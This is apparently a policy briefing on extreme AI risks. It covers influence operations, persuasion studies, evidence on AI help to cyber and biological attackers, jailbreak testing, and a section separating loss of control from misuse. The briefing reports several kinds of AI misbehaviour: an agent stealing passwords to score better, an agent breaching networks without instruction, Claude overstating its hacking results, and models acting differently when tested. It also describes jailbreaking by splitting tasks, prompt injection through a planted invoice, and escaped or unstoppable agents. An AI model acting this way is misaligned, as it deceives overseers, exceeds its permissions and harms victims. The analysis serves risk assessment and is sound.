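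The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, ran at least 21 of the articles. The operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been a shortcut for the Russians and had helped get them caught. He thought AI had helped the Iranians more by giving them prose convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years ago.

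OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so its evidence would not include a campaign run on an open-weight model. The operators' reports to their bosses are also unreliable, and OpenAI caught the Russian operators taking credit for events they had not caused.

Experiments give a better idea of how persuasive AI can be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. So unskilled campaigners would gain most by having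 AI hold the conversation for them. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and AI by 21.3p.

AI seems to be more persuasive because it writes more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

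These participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks, secretly told some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point of support for a specific proposal, and the one-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

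The secret campaign had few chances to work. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the targeted users never encountered the message. Even among people who received the argument, the researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The researchers expected a more divisive issue to produce an even smaller effect. But they kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve a larger effect.

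On this evidence, influence campaigns are misuse but not yet an extreme risk. AI has made each conversation more persuasive, but a hostile state still has to draw people into those conversations. The companies that run popular chatbots already have such conversations with their users, though they are not usually counted as bad actors. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Users quickly noticed because the insertions were so clumsy. Outside auditors could look for subtler attempts by regularly asking chatbots the same political questions and comparing the answers.

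A shift of one point could still decide a close election. Voters can usually vote the winners out at the next election, which limits the harm. The harm would become extreme if the winners prevented another fair election, or if so many people stopped trusting the results that no government could govern with consent. Experiments on individual opinions cannot measure how likely either outcome is.

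## How much AI helps attackers: evidence from cyber security and biology

Cyber attacks and biological weapons are the kinds of misuse that people most often call extreme, but the evidence about them is very different. Cyber security investigators can compare what AI does in tests with what attackers do with it, while biology researchers have to rely on written tests and laboratory trials.

The argument that misuse could be catastrophic depends on several claims. Models must have dangerous skills, and those skills must make real attackers more successful than existing tools would. Attackers must be able to get past a model's safeguards, or find a model without any. Defenders must gain less from AI than attackers do. Someone must then use that advantage to do harm on a national scale or larger.

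### How long a hacking task AI can complete

AISI gives models short, self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how it turns the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is a stricter standard than METR's 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which AISI measured for over a third of the tasks and based on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

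In February 2026, the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which Narayan rounded to five months when he told MPs. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate had been eight months. The change raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

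This test is now largely too easy for the newest models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five. Both models were well ahead of the earlier trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The published figures therefore understate what an attacker could do by letting a model process more text.

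### Breaking into a whole network

A real attack takes many steps, so AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, which a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, which suggested that recent gains were not limited to one company's models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But the network was weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

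AISI intended its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many recommended defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

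*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. If real companies were as easy to attack as the test range, a criminal could attack a hundred of them for about $17,000.

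Real companies differ from the range in several ways, some of which make them harder to attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users, and was smaller than most corporate networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Its results don't show whether a model could avoid detection or cause damage in a live network.

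The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British corporate networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards.

Irregular, the firm that supplied Anthropic's misconfigured test environment, has tested models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. So the autumn's models could attack many more targets than their predecessors, but there is little evidence that they could break into the best-defended ones.

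### AI in real attacks

The NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software that security professionals had developed to test their clients' defences. The attackers connected it to cheap open-weight models, or to commercial ones through illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

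Burnham told MPs six days later that November had brought more reports of such attacks than the previous six months combined. If so, November's figure was more than six times the monthly average for those six months, even though the rise had already begun in September. According to Byrne's transcript, the reports came from both public bodies and private companies. Without totals, nobody can tell whether this means dozens of attacks or thousands.

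Anthropic gave a more detailed account of an earlier case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by presenting their work as defensive testing and splitting it into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

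The NCSC says the 2026 tools provide "an uplift in capability", although they exploit no new weaknesses and offer nothing that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The uplift arises because a human attacker could carry out each step but would work more slowly, miss some openings and cost more. More generally, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale.

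The evidence so far therefore points mainly to a larger number of familiar attacks. These could be very costly for the country without being extreme, because most hurt one organisation at a time. However, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Some hospitals and councils have already suffered such attacks without AI, so the uplift from AI would depend on how much more often the attacks succeeded or how much further they spread.

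### More software flaws, and how many attackers exploit

Many attacks depend on software flaws, and researchers recorded far more flaws in 2026 than in any previous year. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

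Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Microsoft alone listed 1,415 flaws in its October update, up from an average of about 100 a month before June.

These figures mainly show how AI helps defenders. People usually report a flaw so that the software's maker can fix it, but attackers have a strong reason to keep the flaws they find secret, so the totals are weak evidence of what attackers are discovering.

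Cornelißen also reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%, which means that twice as many recorded flaws would lead to twice as many exploited ones. If that share held in both years, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded by mid-November 2026.

Other counts show smaller increases. According to Hinton, Cisco's Talos security researchers found that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. By this measure, the share that attackers exploited fell by about a third. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The organisations use different standards for what counts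 as exploitation, but all their figures suggest that attackers are exploiting more flaws, though the increase is probably smaller than the rise in discoveries.

VulnCheck's research in July suggested that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws found with AI. One of its researchers concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By September, Google's researchers were more worried, concluding that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*).

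Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study published fixes and quickly work out how to attack anyone who had not yet installed them. If so, publishing a fix endangers organisations that are slow to install it, even though it helps those that install it promptly. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the damage, because a single flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations.

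### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems before an attacker does. The British government tried this in Project DROMOS, which it planned as a four-week pilot but then extended to live government systems. Martin reports that it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities" in those systems. Talos expects the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through the existing stock of old code. That would give defenders a lasting benefit, because attackers can't use a flaw once every copy of the software has been fixed.

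But someone still has to fix each flaw after it is found. Anthropic publishes a list of flaws found through Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to powerful models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a VulnCheck review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the others may have been fixed without anyone updating the list. Even so, a maintainer has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it, and AI has not sped up all of these steps equally.

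David Chismon, a technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. But the NCSC's annual review states that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks and can therefore monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. These views are compatible if defenders need time to use their advantage. The NCSC warns that they will gain it only with clear direction and investment.

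Open-weight models limit how much time defenders have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the models that solved Zero Energy in 2027.

Open-weight models may also be much cheaper. An attempt at one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with leading closed models from the previous winter, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford far more attempts at that price.

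How well an organisation manages its computers will probably matter more than whether AI favours attack or defence overall. The NCSC says established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that current tools are noisy enough to detect easily, though future ones may not be. An organisation that patches its software within hours and watches its network may end up safer than before, but one that runs old, unsupported software faces attackers who can now find its weaknesses in minutes. The risk of an extreme attack depends on whether water companies, hospitals and power networks run such software, which tests of AI models can't measure.

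### How AI compares with biologists in tests

AISI's published biology tests cover models released up to October 2025. In one set of questions, models and human experts must explain why an experiment went wrong and what to do about it. According to AISI, biology experts scored 44% on these questions, while the best models scored almost 90% higher, which implies a score of a little over 80%. The first model overtook the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested had done so. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at giving advice based on photographs of laboratory work.

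AISI also asked people with no scientific background to write plans for an experiment with viruses. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those using the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Having 4.7 times the odds of success does not mean being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the AI group. This would still be a large effect, but the participants only had to write a plan, not carry it out.

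Another weakness of the tests is that AI systems marked the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says it is still checking how reliable those systems are. Models also remained poor at some longer tasks, such as designing a useful piece of DNA from start to finish. In laboratory studies that AISI has not published in full, novices with access to AI succeeded at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But people who work harder may ask more questions and also do better, so this link doesn't show that AI caused their success.

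### What happened when novices tried it in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group had AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was well within the range of chance.

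The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as successful at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people somewhat, to 2.62, which would mean it helped a great deal.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed an effect as large as a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%. Doubling a small chance of success could matter a great deal if the result were a dangerous pathogen.

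### Why tests and trials can disagree

A laboratory trial measures what a person can do with a model's help, which a written test of the model's knowledge does not. A test question about a failed experiment already contains the relevant details, but a novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, describe them accurately to the model and recognise a bad answer. Some steps also depend on manual skill, which people mostly learn through practice.

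Small obstacles add up in a long procedure. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and AI raises a novice's chance of getting each of seven steps right from 80% to 95%. Novices get each of the other three, which depend on manual skill, right half the time with or without AI. With these invented figures, the chance of completing all ten steps more than triples, from 2.6% to 8.7%. A test of the seven steps would show the AI performing almost perfectly, yet more than nine in ten novices would still fail the whole procedure, and a trial with 153 people might well find no significant difference.

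AISI's result on written plans and the trial's result in the laboratory can therefore both be right. They suggest that the best test scores are a better guide for officials to what someone with laboratory skills could do than to what a novice could do. Someone with those skills may need advice more than practice. Hong and colleagues did not test such people, who are probably more worrying than complete beginners.

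The trial also does not show how much the models of December 2026 can help a novice. These models are more than a year newer than those tested, and many can work as agents. A newer model might explain procedures more clearly or spot a mistake in a photograph sooner, but it would still not give a novice steady hands. Without a new trial, nobody knows how much these improvements matter. Such trials take months to run and publish, so their results are likely to cover models that developers have already replaced.

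Even if a new trial found a large effect, it would not prove that novices could carry out a mass-casualty attack, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid detection and complete stages of the work that the trial did not include. The government has nevertheless committed money to a programme on AI biosecurity.

### Where developers place their models

Developers rate the danger of their own models against thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning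 of a sudden jump in ability.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In early evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and Constantin reports that AISI's Zero Energy results support that rating for both models.

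Such a rating can mean either that tests have shown a dangerous ability or that the company can't rule one out. Caution is sensible when developers choose safeguards, but a minister who took a precautionary rating as proof of what attackers could do would overstate the evidence. The Critical rating, for instance, refers to well-defended targets, yet GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges.

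### How well safeguards hold

AISI's experts test AI models' safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising requests so that a model answers when it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. By late 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards.

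However, AISI's experts needed much more effort for some systems than for others. They jailbroke one in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Another, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new method, hence the fortyfold increase. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But once someone publishes a jailbreak, anyone can copy it, at least until the developer blocks it, so the difficulty of finding one only delays other attackers.

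This comparison covers only two systems and requests about biological misuse, which developers guard against more carefully than most other kinds. Some recent systems still failed against simple, widely known methods. How well models resisted attack depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation, so more capable models were not noticeably safer.

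OpenAI reports progress on cyber misuse too. In its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got through with the newer model. An attacker can try repeatedly, though every attempt gives OpenAI's monitoring another chance to detect the account. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

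Attackers can avoid the safeguards on closed models by using open-weight models, as some of those reported to the NCSC do. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. Good safeguards on closed models are still useful because they delay attackers from freely using a new ability. Defenders can use that time to fix their systems or, in biology, to improve checks on people who order dangerous materials.

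### Which parts of the misuse argument are well supported

| Claim | Cyber attacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Models have dangerous skills | Well supported | Well supported for advice and planning |
| The skills make real attackers more successful | Well supported for speed, scale and cost, but not against the best-defended targets | Weakly supported for novices and largely untested for people with training |
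| Attackers can get past or avoid safeguards | Well supported | Supported for skilled attackers, less clear for novices |
| Defenders gain less than attackers | Disputed, and likely to vary between organisations | Little direct evidence |
| The result would be extreme harm | Possible, but no attack so far comes close | Plausible for a pathogen that spreads, but no evidence of an attempt succeeding with AI's help |

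In cyber security, evidence now supports every step up to an ordinary serious attack. It is weakest for the step from many such attacks to one that disables essential services across the country for weeks. That would require an attacker to break into several well-defended systems, stay hidden and do damage that engineers could not quickly repair. AISI's cyber ranges do not test the ability to stay hidden or to do such damage.

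In biology, the potential harm is greater than in cyber security, but the evidence that AI makes it more likely is weaker. A larger trial of current models, with participants who already had some laboratory training, would provide better evidence than another set of written questions. If the models clearly helped those participants, the second claim would become much stronger. If they did not, officials would have better reason to think that practical skills and access to materials were still holding attackers back.

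## Telling loss of control and misuse apart

The Bletchley Declaration separated the two risks by intention, which suggests asking whether the harm serves a person's aim or the system's. If a criminal has a chatbot write ransomware, the harm serves the criminal's aim, so this is misuse. If an AI agent steals passwords to score better on a test, it is pursuing something its developers did not want. That points towards loss of control, even if the incident is too small to count as loss of control itself.

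Some harms are neither loss of control nor misuse. If a hospital's model misreads a decimal point and recommends ten times the right dose, the mistake serves nobody's aim, and most people would call it an accident. It is easy to tell whose aim a harm serves when one person or one system does one harmful thing, but harder when several people play a part or the harm happens in stages.

### Five hard cases

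Suppose someone releases an agent designed to be impossible to stop. If they wanted it to do harm, the test points to misuse. But the House of Lords Library describes this as an intentional loss of control. The designer might want to hurt people, or to protect the AI system from interference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people who grow attached to AI systems may have ethical reasons for wanting to free them from restrictions. Such people might not want to harm anyone.

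The test also gives only one answer to a case that has two parts. Releasing the agent served its maker's aim, but if the maker regrets it a week later and can't stop the agent, any further harm is no longer what the maker wants. The police could arrest the maker without slowing the agent down. A model that refused to help build the agent would have been useful only before the agent was released. Afterwards, the companies whose computers it ran on would be best placed to stop it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed making cloud companies legally liable for escaped AI systems on their hardware, which would give them a reason to find and shut down such systems.

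An outsider can also hijack a company's agent without breaking into anything. For example, if an agent pays a company's bills, a fraudster can send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The agent receives both its owner's instructions and the invoice as text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The harm serves the fraudster's aim, so the test correctly puts the blame on the fraudster. It is of little help in choosing a remedy, because the fraudster may never have used an AI model, in which case no developer could have refused their request or banned their account. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the malicious instructions arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. The company could still have limited the damage by letting the agent pay only suppliers that staff had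 approved. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. Stix and colleagues also recommend this principle to protect against loss of control.

Thieves who copy a model may be unable to control it either. Suppose a gang steals a model to commit fraud, and the model starts attacking targets the gang never chose. By this test, the theft is misuse because it served the gang's aims, and the attacks are loss of control because they did not. The test does not settle how to divide blame for the attacks between the gang, which did not foresee them, and the developer, whose security was poor.

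By then the developer could not switch the stolen copy off. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* explains that a developer would need remote access to a user's equipment to stop a model running on it, and that the user could disable the kill switch. Protecting the model's weights before the theft would have worked.

In another case, an AI developer's leaders use AI that they fully control to seize power. They might have it hack their opponents and do the work of officials who would have refused to take part. Under the test, this is clearly misuse, since the AI does exactly what its operators want. But most safeguards against misuse depend on a developer that wants to prevent it, and few companies would ban their own chief executive from using their models. Better alignment would not help, because a model that reliably did what its developers intended would be more useful to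 them in a coup.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even in societies that committed terrible abuses, institutions depended on people, which gave those people some influence. Leaders with enough obedient AI would need fewer people. The test also can't distinguish a seizure of power from ordinary ambition, since a company that uses AI to win customers or lobby MPs is pursuing its leaders' aims too. Courts and voters have to decide which aims are legitimate.

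The remedies must be ones the leaders cannot disable, such as independent audits and legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, names senior management as a possible insider threat. But the measures it lists against insiders, such as background checks and staff training, would hardly restrain the people running the company. The experts who chaired the drafting separately recommended a channel for whistleblowers to report to the EU's AI Office, which would be more useful.

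The test is least clear when an owner orders an agent to make money and it commits a fraud that no one asked for. The test does not specify whether to go by the goal, which the owner chose, or the method, which the system chose. The Australian breach followed a similar pattern. Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, reports that the agent got past the government's security without being directly instructed to.

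What the owner knew helps distinguish loss of control from misuse. If the owner would have forbidden the fraud, the agent was misaligned. An owner who saw implausible profits and chose not to ask about them is much closer to a fraudster. Many owners would fall between the two because they never checked. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant described the view that such negligence might account for most of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

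Developers can test for this behaviour before release. The European Commission's code calls it "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the model's position would have. Owners can require a person to approve large or unusual transactions. A law that made owners pay for their agents' frauds would give them a reason to do so, although it can be hard to work out who is liable when several agents are involved.

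These cases are easier to analyse if investigators apply the test to each act separately and ask who could have prevented it. In the case of the stolen model, the gang is responsible for the theft, which the developer could have prevented with better security. Anyone trying to stop the later attacks has to deal with a system that nobody controls.

### Three ways of classifying the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside everyday unreliability such as made-up facts. Policymakers can use these categories to see whether a problem starts with a user, a system or the way society uses many systems. But "malfunction" is an odd word for a system competently pursuing the wrong goal. The same chapter also discusses two cases in which someone intends the outcome: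 prompt injection and directing AI to undermine control.

The European Commission's code goes mainly by the kind of harm. Companies that sign it, which is voluntary, must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation

A company can use this list without knowing who might cause the harm. The first entry covers both a terrorist's attack and a laboratory's mistake, and the break-in at Hugging Face arguably belongs under both cyber attacks and loss of control. The list omits seizure of power, and the code mentions concentration of power only as an example of further risks that companies should consider.

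The two documents also use the word "systemic" differently. In the international report, systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and include possible job losses. In EU law, they are risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack by one terrorist group would be a systemic risk under EU law, but the international report would class it as malicious use.

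Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argue that this draws attention to the last step before the harm, where a person misused the technology or a system failed, and away from the pressures that made the harm likely.

Their best example is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better vision software would not have removed that pressure.

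Sometimes a technology contributes to harm without malfunctioning or being misused in any obvious way. Some historians think Europe's railways, working as intended, helped to cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, which shows how hard it is to prove a structural cause even a century later.

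Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person or organisation had behaved differently. If not, the cause is probably structural. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The incidents of summer 2026 look partly structural by this standard. AISI described its own risky test settings as common practice, so replacing one careless tester would probably not have changed much.

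Structural explanations can excuse everyone. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they still chose to turn off the brake. Most disasters have both structural causes and someone at fault, so it is best to look for both.

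The table shows how the classifications would probably treat the five cases, and gives a structural cause that investigators might look for in each.

| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | European Commission's code | Possible structural cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent built to be unstoppable | Loss of control, even though someone intended it | Loss of control | Cloud companies gain little by checking what they host |
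| Hijacked agent | Malfunction, caused by a deliberate attack | Depends on the harm | Firms adopt agents before they can secure them |
| Stolen model that escapes the thieves | Malicious use, then loss of control | Loss of control | Developers race to release models and neglect security |
| Leaders who seize power | Malicious use, but no chapter covers it | Concentration of power, outside the four main risks | Very few firms have the most capable models |
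| Fraud that no one asked for | Malfunction | "Lawlessness", a possible source of other risks | Owners keep the profits and others bear the losses |

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible catastrophe they call gradual disempowerment, in which people would lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI had replaced them in the roles that made those institutions responsive to them. This would involve neither a bad actor nor an AI turning against people.

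People now influence institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, and a company has a reason to please customers whose wages pay for its products. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American economic output at around 60%, and consumer spending at around 70%. They argue that people have hardly noticed how much institutions' dependence on them protects them, because they have never lived without it.

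A firm could replace some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its rivals would have to do the same or lose business. Wages would fall as a share of the economy, so households would have less to spend and companies would respond less to what they want. The government would raise more of its money by taxing AI companies' profits and depend less on its workers' goodwill. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Each change would make the next one easier, and people who object would have less and less power to stop the process.

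In the milder version of this outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably on investments or a state income but have little say in where the economy goes. In the worse version, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

The test of aims does not identify a culprit here. Each company that automates serves its owners' aims, and each AI system does what its company wants, but nobody intends the final result. Even a perfectly obedient AI accountant replaces a human one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems is not enough.

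Researchers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment counts as loss of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, include it as one way loss of control could happen, whereas Stix and colleagues left it out. It is an extreme form of passive loss of control. It goes further than cases where officials stop checking a system's decisions, because people might watch the whole process closely and still be unable to change it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen in society, by managing how AI is adopted and making sure people's needs are met.

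The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI remained poor at some important kinds of work, employers would still need people for it, and those people would keep some bargaining power. Political influence also depends less on work than the argument implies. Most British pensioners do not work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both countries still depend on millions of workers, and that nobody knows how a democracy would behave if it did not. That is fair, but then the later steps of the argument rest more on reasoning than on evidence. The early steps are easier to check, for example by tracking labour's share of national income.

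### What depends on the answer

If a person misused a model, that person is primarily to blame. The police and the NCSC would use account records, payments and messages to try to establish who they were and what they wanted. If an agent acted against its owner's wishes, there may be no criminal, and responsibility moves to the people who built, tested and deployed it. Investigators would then need engineers who could study the agent's training, permissions and written reasoning. Comparing companies would reveal a structural cause, and a regulator or a select committee is better placed to do that than the police.

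Investigators can help tell the two apart by giving other copies of the model the same task under the same conditions. If the model was misaligned, some copies will probably misbehave again. If it was following a criminal's instructions, copies without those instructions should behave normally. A single run without misbehaviour proves little, though, because AISI's agents misbehaved in only some of their runs, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

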